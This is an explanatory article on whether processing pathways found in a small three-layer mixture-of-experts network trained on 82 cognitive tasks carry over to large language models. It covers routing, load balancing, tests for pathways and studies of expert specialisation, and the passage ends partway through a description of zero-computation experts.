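# Do Pathways Found in Small Modular Networks Persist in Larger Models and on Harder Tasks?

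## How modular networks route their inputs, and what counts as a pathway

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each input. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each input and sets how much each one contributes. A conventional, or dense, network uses all of its weights on every input. The main appeal of the MoE design is that adding experts gives a model more weights in which to store what it learns while barely changing the computation per input.

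The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), in which a handful of very simple networks, called experts, and a "gating network", now called a router, learned to tell four vowels apart. Different experts came to handle different pairs of vowels, and the mixture needed about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network of similar size. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) turned the mixture from a whole model into a layer inside a larger one, with up to thousands of experts, and used it for language modelling and translation. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) then simplified the routing for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

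Most large open-weight language models (those whose weights anyone can download) now work this way. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reported that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all MoEs. Among the 2026 releases in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, no dense model has more than 33 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the largest MoE, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

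### Inside one MoE layer

A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at one step. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. In a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part typically holds a large share of the model's weights. As Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, an MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward part with several, called experts, which usually have the same shape but different weights.

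Write x for the token's vector and N for the number of experts. The router is usually a single matrix W. Multiplying x by W gives N raw scores, h₁ to h_N, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the k selected experts

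where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. For one token, the raw scores are 2, 0, 1 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.644, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.032, so the layer runs only experts 1 and 3. If expert 1 returns the number 10 and expert 3 returns −4 (real experts return vectors), the output is 0.644 × 10 + 0.237 × (−4), or about 5.5. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they sum to 1. Shazeer and colleagues did this by applying softmax only to the selected experts' scores, which here gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269 and an output of about 6.2.

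The router is trained along with the rest of the network, without labels for which expert suits which token. Training uses gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Selecting the top k experts gives no useful gradient because the selection changes abruptly, but the router still receives a gradient through the probability pᵢ, which multiplies the expert's output. Shazeer and colleagues thought that k had to be at least 2 so that the router could compare experts, but Fedus and colleagues got good results with k = 1.

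Each MoE layer normally has its own router, which repeats this calculation for every token. In a model with 48 such layers and k = 8, the routers make 384,000 expert selections for a text of 1,000 tokens. Claims about structure in routing describe patterns in these selections.

### Why routers collapse

The formula above doesn't make the router use all of its experts. The experts are random at the start of training, and one of them happens to be slightly more useful than the others. The router raises that expert's score, so the expert receives more tokens and more updates, improves faster, and gets a higher score again. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to settle on the same few experts for everything, and they called the imbalance self-reinforcing. This outcome is usually called routing collapse.

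Jacobs and colleagues found something similar in 1991. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three had a weight of effectively zero. This did no harm, because two or three experts were enough for four vowels. But in a large language model, an idle expert wastes memory. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second problem, which is that large models spread their experts over many processors, so an overloaded expert slows the whole calculation. In the Switch Transformer, each expert also had a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond it skipped the layer.

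The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective. Shazeer and colleagues used two penalties. Fedus and colleagues reduced them to one:

load-balancing loss = N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ, over all N experts

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens in a batch that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the same batch. If four experts are used evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4, and the loss is 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1. If the router sends every token to expert 1 with probability 1, the loss is 4 × (1 × 1) = 4. A milder imbalance, with token shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 and average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, gives a loss of 1.3. The factor N keeps the loss for even use at 1 regardless of the number of experts.

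Both quantities are needed because fᵢ is a count and so has no gradient. Pᵢ is differentiable, and the penalty's gradient with respect to Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so the penalty most strongly discourages routing to the busiest experts. Fedus and colleagues multiplied the whole term by 0.01, which was enough to balance the load without overwhelming the main objective. When k is above 1, each token counts towards several experts. DeepSeek (2024) corrects for this in its V3 technical report by dividing fᵢ by k.

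The loss can miss collapse. A router that gives expert 1 a slightly higher probability than the others for every token, with P₁ = 0.26, scores only 1.04, although the other three experts receive nothing. *Robust Experts* (2025) applied the loss to an image-recognition network with eight experts and still found extreme under-use of some of them. An entropy-based penalty spread the inputs more evenly. DeepSeek relies mainly on another method, which adds a small bias to each expert's score when selecting the top k. After each training step, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

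A router can balance its load and still form specialised routes. If half the tokens in a batch come from arithmetic and half from French, the router can split the arithmetic evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the French evenly between experts 3 and 4. Each expert then gets a quarter of the tokens, and the loss can stay at its balanced value of 1, even though the two subjects share no experts. The loss is computed from averages over a batch, and Qiu and colleagues found that the choice of batch affects how far experts specialise.

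### Pathways and expert paths

This section distinguishes two similar terms. An expert path is the sequence of top-scoring experts, one per layer, that a single token passes through. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) write it as a list (e₁, e₂, …) in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, and Ye and colleagues use the same definition over a band of consecutive layers. The path is an incomplete record of the token's routing. In the worked example above, it would include expert 1 but omit expert 3, which supplied more than a quarter of the combined weight.

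A pathway is a group of experts across layers that together carry out a task or kind of task. For example, if the tokens of addition problems in a network with three MoE layers follow the expert paths (1, 3, 2), (1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4), the candidate pathway for addition is expert 1 in the first layer, experts 2 and 3 in the second, and experts 2 and 4 in the third. It is only a candidate because the paths show which experts the router selected, but not whether those experts are sufficient for addition or whether subtraction uses exactly the same ones. A researcher can read expert paths off any model whose weights are available, but needs experiments to establish a pathway.

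### Three tests for a pathway

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) propose experiments to test whether pathways are consistent, self-sufficient and distinct. They applied these experiments to a three-layer network trained on 82 cognitive tasks.

Consistency means that separately trained networks route the same tasks in similar ways. If the tasks shape a network's structure, two networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar structures. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so expert 5 in one network need not correspond to expert 5 in another. Researchers therefore have to compare properties that don't depend on the numbering, such as the sizes of the experts or which tasks share them.

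It is also by far the most expensive test to run on a large model. Cook and colleagues' network trains in about an hour on one graphics processor, so it is easy to train repeatedly. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's full training at about $5.6 million, so twenty copies would cost more than $110 million.

A pathway is self-sufficient if performance holds when the experts outside it are removed. For one token in one layer, top-k routing guarantees this because the unselected experts contribute nothing to the output. The test is informative only for a whole task, whose tokens may together use nearly every expert in the model. Frequency of use is a poor substitute for this test, because an expert that handles one token in fifty may handle the token on which the answer depends.

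Distinctness means that different groups of tasks use different pathways. Without this requirement, a collapsed router, which sends every input to the same few experts, would look like a success. Removing the other experts would not hurt performance, and retrained copies could easily resemble one another, even though the experts do not divide the work. An engineer could also produce distinct and self-sufficient routes by assigning tasks to experts at random and training the network around that assignment. Only a comparison with a network trained on a different random assignment would show that the tasks did not determine the routes.

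Cook and colleagues treat these three tests as independent. They would prefer a single measure of how far a network has formed pathways, but none exists yet. Most studies of large models provide evidence on one or two of the three.

### What can grow

Cook and colleagues trained a small model on relatively simple tasks, and they write that finding out whether their methods scale would take larger models and more difficult tasks. "Larger" and "harder" cover at least six different quantities:

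- Total parameters, meaning all the weights in the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.
- Active parameters, the weights used for any one token. In V3 that is 37 billion.
- The number of experts in each layer.
- Training data, which for language models means tokens. V3 had 14.8 trillion.
- The number of tasks.
- The difficulty of each task.

Measures of a modular network's scale can change separately, and sometimes in opposite directions. Shazeer and colleagues compared models with 4 to 4,096 experts at roughly equal computation, with 4 experts active for each input, so total parameters grew enormously while active parameters hardly grew. Qiu and colleagues' 43-billion-parameter model has the same number of experts per layer as their 15-billion-parameter model and more than twice the active parameters, but it was trained on less than a third of the data.

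A finding can hold when a network grows in one of these ways and fail when it grows in another, because each affects the router differently. Adding experts while holding k fixed reduces the number of tokens each expert learns from. With 4 experts active out of 4, a million tokens give every expert a million examples, whereas with 4 active out of 4,096 the average is under a thousand. Having more experts allows finer specialisation, but it also allows many nearly equivalent ways to divide the work, and separately trained networks may end up with different ones. Distinctness could therefore improve while consistency gets worse.

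A large model can use only a tiny fraction of its possible expert paths. Gu and colleagues calculate that 24 layers of 16 experts allow about 10²⁹ paths, compared with roughly 10¹³ tokens in a typical large training run. Each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by 16, and data sets don't grow that fast.

Making experts bigger may weaken the pressure towards separate pathways, because one large expert may handle several tasks that smaller experts would have had to divide. Adding tasks without adding experts forces tasks to share experts, which need not hurt performance but does make pathways less distinct. Harder tasks are a problem mainly for self-sufficiency. A long mathematical problem may require reading, recall, algebra and checking in turn, and the experts needed for all of these could make up most of the network. Ordinary text is also not divided into tasks, so researchers studying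 language models have to substitute something like subject domain or token type.

A released language model differs from Cook and colleagues' network in all six quantities, and usually in the kind of expert too. If a pathway appears in the small network but not in the large one, that comparison alone cannot identify which difference is responsible.

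## A three-layer network trained on 82 cognitive tasks

Cook and colleagues built their network to study the brain, whose regions differ in size, wiring and cell type but work together in groups that depend on the task. They wanted to know whether such groups form by themselves or need some further pressure. Their artificial network needed further pressure to form them. A plain mixture of unequal experts did badly on all three tests for pathways, and the results improved only after three changes to the training. They call the changed network the Mixture-of-Pathways model.

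### The network and its tasks

The network has three layers, each with three experts and a router. One expert is a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The other two, with 16 and 32 neurons, are gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next. The router is also a GRU, with 64 neurons.

The routers apply softmax to the three scores and use the resulting weights to sum the outputs of all three experts. Every expert therefore contributes at least a little at every time step, whereas the routers in most language models select only the top k experts.

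The 82 tasks come from Mod-Cog, a collection of short exercises like those neuroscientists use to study perception, memory and decisions. In one of the simplest, the network receives a value and outputs it once a "fixation" signal turns off. In a decision-making task, it receives several brief stimuli and must output the value that was strongest on average. Other tasks add a delay during which the network must retain a stimulus, or require a response that drifts steadily in one direction. Trials last 0.8 to 3 seconds and are divided into 100-millisecond steps, with an average of about 20 steps per trial.

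At each step the network receives the fixation signal, two stimuli of 16 numbers each, and a label that identifies the current task. During the response period it outputs one of 16 values.

### Learned pathway complexity

To compare separately trained networks, Cook and colleagues reduced each task's routing to a single number, which they call learned pathway complexity (LPC):

LPCᵢ = (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ Σⱼ wᵢⱼₜ · sⱼ²

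Here Tᵢ is the number of time steps in task i, wᵢⱼₜ is the weight that the router gives expert j at step t, and sⱼ is the number of neurons in expert j, which is 0 for a skip connection. The formula squares sⱼ because the memory needed to store an expert's weights grows with the square of its number of neurons.

Suppose the router of one layer, at one step, puts a weight of 0.5 on the skip connection, 0.3 on the 16-neuron expert and 0.2 on the 32-neuron expert. That layer's complexity is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 256 + 0.2 × 1,024 = 281.6. The task's complexity is the sum over the three layers, averaged over the steps. It ranges from 0, if the network uses only skip connections, to 3,072, if it uses only the large experts.

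Different routing weights can produce the same complexity. A weight of 1 on the 16-neuron expert gives 256, as does a weight of 0.25 on the 32-neuron expert with the rest on the skip connection. The sum also doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Two networks could therefore have the same complexity for all 82 tasks and still use different experts.

### Three changes to the training

Cook and colleagues trained 20 copies of the baseline network from different random starting weights. They calculated a complexity for each of the 82 tasks in each copy, then correlated these values between every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.03, so knowing which tasks used large experts in one network barely helped predict which tasks would use them in another.

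Cook and colleagues first penalised routing through larger experts by adding each task's complexity, multiplied by 0.00001, to the training loss. The average correlation rose to 0.15, which is low but significantly above the baseline.

The second change was to divide this cost by the network's current error on the task:

penalty for task i = α · LPCᵢ / (Lᵢ + ε)

Here α is the multiplier of 0.00001, Lᵢ is the error (the loss during the response period), and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a task's complexity is 1,000, the penalty is 0.01 while the error is 1, and about 1 once the error has fallen to 0.01. The penalty for using large experts is therefore small while the network is learning a task and large once it has mastered it. Without this scaling, the network can get stuck using skip connections, which avoid the penalty but don't solve the task. With the scaling,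 the average correlation rose to 0.71.

The pathways in the baseline networks were also not self-sufficient. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert whose weight was below 0.025, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 16.4%, possibly because a low weight doesn't guarantee a small contribution. The experts use ReLU, an activation function with no upper limit, so an expert with a weight of 0.02 can still change the result if its output is large enough.

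The third change, expert dropout, dealt with this by randomly switching off low-weight experts during training. An expert with a weight of 0.1 or more always stays on. Below that, the probability of switching it off rises linearly, from 0 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.8 at a weight of 0. After this training, blocking the low-weight experts reduced accuracy only from 85.8% to 74.4%. These numbers come from the paper's main text. The figure caption gives 15.1% instead of 16.4% for the baseline, and a fall from 86.5% to 77.7% with dropout.

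Before any experts were blocked, the error rate was 14.2% with dropout and 1.8% without it, almost eight times as high, though Cook and colleagues describe dropout's effect on performance as relatively minor. Dropout also reduced consistency from 0.71 to 0.51. The final model therefore trades some accuracy and consistency for greater self-sufficiency.

### Whether different tasks use different routes

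For the distinctness test, Cook and colleagues recorded the routing weights over 50 trials of each task. They averaged the weights within each of three phases: before the stimulus, during the stimulus, and during the response. This gave 27 numbers per task, one for each of the nine experts in each phase. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the tasks into ten groups, putting tasks with similar numbers together.

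In the full model, routing changed a lot within a trial. Before the stimulus appeared, the network relied mainly on skip connections, since it had nothing to process yet. Most tasks stayed on this route until the response phase, when the task groups took different routes. Even then, the 32-neuron experts had an average weight of only 0.11 in the group that relied on them most. A few groups contained more than 20 tasks and many contained only a handful. The baseline spread its tasks more evenly over the ten groups, and its groups used similar combinations of experts.

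The statistical evidence that the routes are distinct is weak. Cook and colleagues report that the largest group was significantly larger in the full model than in the baseline (p = 0.014). But k-means returns ten groups for any network, however similar its routes are, and a larger group means that more tasks share a route. A router that was starting to collapse could produce the same result. The average weights of the groups are better evidence, because they show that different groups use different combinations of experts, but Cook and colleagues don't measure the size of that difference.

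### Harder tasks and larger experts

To measure difficulty independently of the model, Cook and colleagues trained a separate 64-neuron GRU on each task and counted the training steps it needed to reach 99% accuracy. They repeated this five times per task and took the median.

Harder tasks had higher pathway complexity in the full model but not in the baseline. A shorter conference paper on the same model, *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.12 for the baseline and 0.62 with the scaled routing cost, averaged over five networks without dropout. In that paper, the baseline's complexities lie roughly between 1,200 and 1,600. Equal weights on all the experts would give 1,280, so the baseline may have barely distinguished between experts of different sizes. The scaled cost lowered the range to roughly 600 to 1,000.

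Cook and colleagues also disabled the 32-neuron expert in every layer, by analogy with brain injuries that impair people on hard tasks but usually not on simple ones. The full model still solved the simplest tasks with high accuracy but did much worse on the difficult ones. This shows that the model needs its large experts for the hard tasks, which the routing weights alone could not establish. The baseline fell to near chance on every task, but this is less informative because it also broke down when it lost experts with weights below 0.025.

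Task difficulty also affected how pathways changed during training. After the first of ten epochs, pathway complexity had increased more for harder tasks (a correlation of 0.31). It then fell gradually, whereas for the simplest tasks it fell from the start. Cook and colleagues compare this with findings that animals rely on the cortex while learning some skills but much less afterwards. The scaled cost should produce the later fall anyway, because it penalises large experts more heavily as the error shrinks.

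In the baseline, the correlation was reversed, at −0.48. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the baseline minimising its routing loss and so moving unsolved tasks to simple routes too early. But in their appendix they define the baseline as having no routing loss, so this explanation can't apply to it.

Cook and colleagues presented the final version of the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A summary on the site Paper Notes lists further results from that version, in which Cook and colleagues varied the training settings:

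| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of difficulty with complexity | Correlation of difficulty with early rise in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1% | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Full model | 83.0% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Full model without dropout | 90.1% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Routing cost ten times stronger | 69.0% | −0.57 | −0.37 |
| Routing cost ten times weaker | 89.7% | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Baseline accuracy is lower here than the 98.2% in the dropout experiment, and the summary gives no reason for the difference. Based on these figures, dropout lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points.

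The table also shows how much the results depend on the settings. When the routing penalty is ten times stronger, the relationship between difficulty and complexity reverses, presumably because the network sends the hardest tasks along low-penalty routes and fails to solve them. The early rise in complexity for hard tasks almost disappears without dropout, which Cook and colleagues had added for a different reason. They chose the strength of the routing penalty because it worked well for this network, and they suggest looking for a better way to choose it. Someone training a larger network would have to find a new value, and each attempt would take much more compute.

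### How much the training builds in

The consistency test measures learned pathway complexity, which the training objective also penalizes, so the penalty alone might give networks similar complexities. However, lowering complexity overall doesn't determine which tasks get more complex pathways. The unscaled routing cost provides partial evidence that the penalty isn't enough, since it penalizes the same quantity but only raised the correlation to 0.15.

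The objection is harder to answer for the scaled cost, which is reduced for each task by an amount that depends on how badly the network is doing on that task. If the same tasks are hard for all 20 networks, their cost will be reduced in all 20, and the complexities will tend to correlate across networks. So the correlation of 0.71 is good evidence that the tasks, rather than the random starting weights, largely determine how much computation each task gets, but much weaker evidence that the networks arrive at the same routes. Comparing which tasks share experts in each network would be a better test of that.

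Dropout raises a similar issue, since the training and the test both switch off low-weight experts. An expert with a weight of 0.025 was already off 60% of the time during training. The result shows that a network can learn to work without its minor experts when trained with dropout, but not that self-sufficient pathways would form without it. Disabling the large experts is a somewhat more independent test, because it removes them at every step regardless of their weight.

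The network also receives the task's identity as an input. It needs this because some of the decision-making tasks present the same kind of stimuli and differ only in which of the two channels determines the correct response. But the label also makes it much easier for a router to separate the tasks. A language model, by contrast, has to infer from the text whether it is dealing with arithmetic or French, and a single sentence can contain both.

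Finally, each layer has only three experts, so there are 27 expert paths at each step, compared with about 10²⁹ in Gu and colleagues' example. The method also depends on the three experts differing in size. If every expert had s neurons, the complexity of each layer would be s² for every task, because the routing weights sum to 1. The routing penalty would then be constant, so the router could not learn from it, and the consistency test would have no differences between tasks to correlate.

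So the method can't be applied directly to an ordinary MoE language model, whose experts are all the same size. A developer would first have to give the experts different sizes, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that unequal sizes alone do not improve such models.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the test on larger models and harder tasks that Cook and colleagues left open. The most similar language model is probably MiCRo. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues built it by dividing the layers of a pretrained model into four expert modules (*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, 2026). Each module corresponds to a human brain network, such as those for language, logic and social reasoning, and removing a module substantially lowers performance on benchmarks that need it.

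However, AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the modules' roles in advance and used a training curriculum to instil them. MiCRo therefore shows that a language model can have specialised modules, but not that a routing cost would produce them. Developers have also trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to have removable groups of experts, again by a different method.

### When separate modules specialise

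Experiments on other small networks help show which of these findings are general. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) studied whether a network built in separate parts also divides the work between them. The network has two recurrent modules. Neurons within a module are fully connected, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exist.

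The network sees two handwritten digits. It has to report one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if one is odd and one is even. This task seems ideal for a division of labour, because each module can recognise one digit and then only needs to send the other module one bit, indicating whether its digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured how separate the modules were with a standard quantity from network theory, Q, which for this network is:

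Q = (1 − p) / (2 · (1 + p))

Q is 0 when all the possible connections exist and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as they disappear. To find out whether the modules had specialised, the researchers trained another network to read each digit from the activity of one module. They rescaled its accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect recognition scored 1. If module A scores 0.9 for the first digit and 0.3 for the second, its specialisation is the difference, 0.6. If module B has the same scores in reverse, its specialisation is −0.6. The specialisation of the whole network is half the difference between the modules' values, also 0.6.

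With 25 neurons in each module and p at 0.1, there are about 62 connections in each direction and Q is 0.41, more than 80% of its maximum of 0.5. But specialisation was still weak in this range and rose sharply only as Q came very close to the maximum. Béna and Goodman got similar results from two other measures, one based on disabling a module and the other on correlations in its activity. As in Cook and colleagues' baseline, building a network out of separate parts was not enough to make the parts specialise.

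Béna and Goodman then varied the size of the modules, the number of connections between them and how strongly the two digits were correlated. When the correlation was strong, the modules didn't specialise, because recognising one digit revealed a lot about the other. Limited resources encouraged specialisation. When each module saw only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections. When both modules saw both digits, it depended mainly on module size, and the modules specialised at around the point where one module was too small to recognise both digits.

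An MoE layer resembles the version in which both modules see both digits, because the router can send any token to any expert. So these results support the idea behind the routing cost, which also works by making computation scarce. They also support the expectation that larger experts will specialise less if the tasks stay the same.

In practice, though, developers train larger language models on more data and expect them to do more. No single expert could store everything in trillions of tokens, so a large expert may be just as constrained as a small one. In Béna and Goodman's network, the important factor is a module's size relative to its task, which can't be determined from a parameter count.

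Specialisation also changed during a trial. In well-connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules started to communicate. When the digits appeared at random times, each module specialised in the other digit while only that one was visible, and in its own digit once that appeared. Some of this specialisation disappeared once both digits were present. Averaging an expert's activity over a whole text could hide such changes.

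Béna and Goodman point out that if a fixed notion of specialisation already fails in their small networks on simple tasks, it is unlikely to be adequate for more complex systems. They add that the simplicity of the set-up may also prevent forms of specialisation that would emerge elsewhere. They measured only the two modules they had built in, so they could have missed specialised groups of neurons that span both modules.

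Whether a network looks modular can depend on what researchers measure. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. Networks with the softplus activation function looked modular even at the level of single neurons. Networks with tanh did not, but a similar separation between tasks appeared in combinations of neurons. A study that finds no specialised experts may therefore have measured the wrong unit.

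Specialised groups can also form in a network with no built-in modules. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes one with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained on five related rules for processing binary sequences. A penalty during training favoured solutions that use few weights. The researchers silenced the weights one at a time to find which ones each rule depended on. With only the weights for one rule active, the network kept a substantial part of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. Separately trained networks showed the same pattern.

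This is useful support for Cook and colleagues, because here the researchers identified the groups using a quantity other than the penalty. But each rule has its own section of the output, which already separates the tasks at one end of the network.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) argues, like Béna and Goodman, that separate modules don't necessarily acquire meaningful roles. Rossigneux applied another kind of pressure by making groups of neurons compete for each input and using only the winning group. On ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the groups specialised in different classes, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. At least some specialisation therefore survives a move from artificial stimuli to more realistic data.

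### More rules make specialisation harder to learn

These studies don't show what happens as the number of tasks grows. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with artificial data for which they knew the ideal division of labour. In the simplest version, the network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that specifies a rule. The correct answer is:

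y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

Each rule has its own values of α and β. If a rule has α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2. If another has α = 0.5 and β = 1, the same inputs give 5.5. Mittal and colleagues used between 2 and 32 rules and always gave the modular networks as many modules as there were rules, so perfect specialisation meant one module per rule. They compared four kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

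- A single undivided network.
- A modular network that learns its routing from the whole input.
- A modular network that learns its routing from the rule label alone, so that the two numbers can't distract it.
- A modular network with a fixed assignment of one module to each rule.

They repeated the comparison with feed-forward, attention-based and recurrent modules, at five sizes, and with several sets of rules and random starting weights. In total they trained about 20,000 networks.

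They measured collapse and specialisation separately. One measure of collapse is 1 − R · m, where R is the number of modules and m is the share of the work done by the least-used module. If four modules do 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the work, the result is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. If one module does nothing, the result is 1. One measure of specialisation is based on how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Both measures are needed because random routing uses all the modules equally but doesn't specialise any of them.

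Both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased, even in the networks that routed on the rule label alone. Those networks did only slightly better than the ones that had to use the whole input. So giving the router the identity of the task, as Cook and colleagues did, does not guarantee that it will learn to separate the tasks.

The networks with a fixed assignment usually performed best, and their advantage was greatest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, an undivided network often did as well or better. As the number of rules grew, specialisation became both more valuable and harder to learn. Mittal and colleagues proved that a network with learned routing can reproduce the fixed assignment, given enough capacity, but training didn't find this ideal solution.

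That solution becomes harder to reach as the number of rules grows. If each rule were assigned to a module at random, every rule would get its own module half of the time with two rules, 9% of the time with four, and about once in 5.6 trillion attempts with 32. Training does better than random choice, but the number of partly wrong assignments grows extremely fast.

Cook and colleagues' results don't show whether a router could learn to divide many tasks among many similar experts, which is closer to the situation in a language model. Their network had only three experts per layer for 82 tasks, so the tasks had to share experts, and the routing penalty favoured the smaller ones.

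However, Mittal and colleagues' results may be too pessimistic about language models. The researchers didn't tune the training settings for each kind of network, and the rules were much simpler than anything in natural language. They also didn't use load balancing, although they suggested it as a possible remedy for collapse.

Load balancing might spread work across all the experts without making them specialise. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares three training objectives. With the ordinary objective, the router spread each task's tokens over many experts, and adding a load-balancing loss didn't produce a clear match between tasks and experts either. The router sent each task mainly to one expert only when a loss explicitly rewarded such a match. All three objectives led to similar accuracy, so the ordinary one put little pressure on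 the router to separate the tasks.

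## Experts of different sizes, and experts that do nothing, in language models

Unlike ordinary MoE language models, Cook and colleagues' network had experts of different sizes and, with the right training, used more computation for harder tasks. Developers have tried both ideas in language models, mainly to get better predictions from the same amount of computation. Mixing expert sizes has brought little benefit by itself. Varying the amount of computation has worked better, but the amount mostly varies with the difficulty of individual tokens, not of the whole task.

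### Mixing two sizes of expert

In *Slicing and Dicing*, the largest study of unequal experts, researchers trained over 2,000 language models, each with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion parameters in total. They measured each expert's size as a fraction of the feed-forward part of a comparable dense model. To keep the computation per token constant, they ran two experts at a time if each was half the size of that part, four if each was a quarter, and so on.

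Each layer of the mixed models had two groups of experts of different sizes. One version had 8 experts of size 1/2 and 16 of size 1/4, and every token went through one of the larger experts and two of the smaller ones. The active size was 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1, the same as in the dense model. Two comparison models had the same total and active parameters but only one size of expert. One had 16 experts of size 1/2, and the other had 32 of size 1/4. The mixed model's prediction error was between or close to those of the comparison models, and other combinations of sizes gave the same pattern, so a developer would do as well by choosing the better single size.

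This result is limited evidence about Cook and colleagues' method because every token used exactly one large expert and two small ones, so the router couldn't send easy tokens to small experts and hard tokens to large ones. Training also included no routing penalty, and one based on the number of weights used would have been the same for every token. Unequal expert sizes alone also had little effect in the small network, so the two results agree. The full method remains untested in language models.

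Wang and colleagues reported gains from unequal experts in an earlier design, HMoE (2024). But HMoE also let the number of experts vary with the router's confidence, and its training objective favored the smaller experts. That objective, which resembles Cook and colleagues' routing cost, may explain why HMoE benefited from unequal experts and the later models did not.

*Slicing and Dicing* covers several other design choices, most of which mattered little. Adding a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router decides, left the prediction error about the same or slightly higher. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, found that a shared expert reduced the error by about 0.02. However, their routing method can leave a token with no other expert in a layer, and they suspect this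 is why the shared expert helps.

The choice of load-balancing settings made little difference to how well models with up to 128 experts per layer predicted text. With many more experts, adjusting a bias for each expert made predictions worse, possibly because the adjustments were too coarse. The researchers changed each bias in steps of 0.001, which is about the average routing probability with 1,024 experts. They did not measure how far the experts specialised, so settings with similar results could still produce different pathways.

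Adding experts helped much more than any of this. Predictions improved as the total number of weights grew, even when the experts held 128 times as many weights as the model used for one token. But splitting a dense model's feed-forward part into two, four or eight smaller parts that all stayed active made predictions worse. So dividing a network into parts helped only if it also allowed more weights.

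### Results that changed with scale

At 10 and 20 million active parameters, every MoE model did worse than the dense model of the same active size. From 50 million upwards, even poorly configured MoEs often did better. (In a check with five random seeds at 50 million, the dense model has the lower error, 5.38 against 5.70, which doesn't fit this pattern.)

The cause was training data, not size alone. The researchers had trained each model on about 20 tokens per active parameter, so the smallest models had seen the least text. When they trained the 10-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens instead of 200 million, and the 20-million-parameter models on 2 billion instead of 400 million, the MoEs beat the dense models at these sizes too. Active parameters multiplied by tokens, a rough measure of training computation, came to 4 × 10¹⁶ in both cases, close to the 5 × 10¹⁶ of the original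 50-million-parameter runs.

So a small modular network may fail to show some benefit because it needs more training. The parameter counts can also be misleading, because in the "10-million-parameter" models only about 111,000 active parameters lie outside the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

The best expert size also depended on the model's active parameters, though hardly at all on its total parameters. The last column below converts the fractions into numbers of neurons:

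| Active parameters | Neurons in the dense feed-forward part | Best expert size | Neurons in the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 960 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 240 to 480 |
| 110 million | 1,728 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 216 to 432 |
| 300 million | 3,328 | 1/8 or less | 416 or fewer |

The best fraction falls as the model grows, but the number of neurons per expert stays in roughly the same range. Models with 50 million active parameters did best with two to four experts running at once, and those with 300 million did best with at least eight. Expert paths are therefore less informative in larger models, because a path records only the top-scoring expert in each layer. The trend may not continue in much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 100 times as many active parameters as the largest of these models.

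### Experts that do no work

A fixed number of equal-sized experts gives every token the same amount of computation. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MoE++*, changed this without giving the working experts different sizes. They added zero-computation experts, which do no work or almost none, so that choosing one saves computation. There are three kinds:

- A zero expert outputs zero.
- A copy expert outputs its input unchanged.
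- A constant expert outputs a mixture of its input and a fixed vector that it learned in training.

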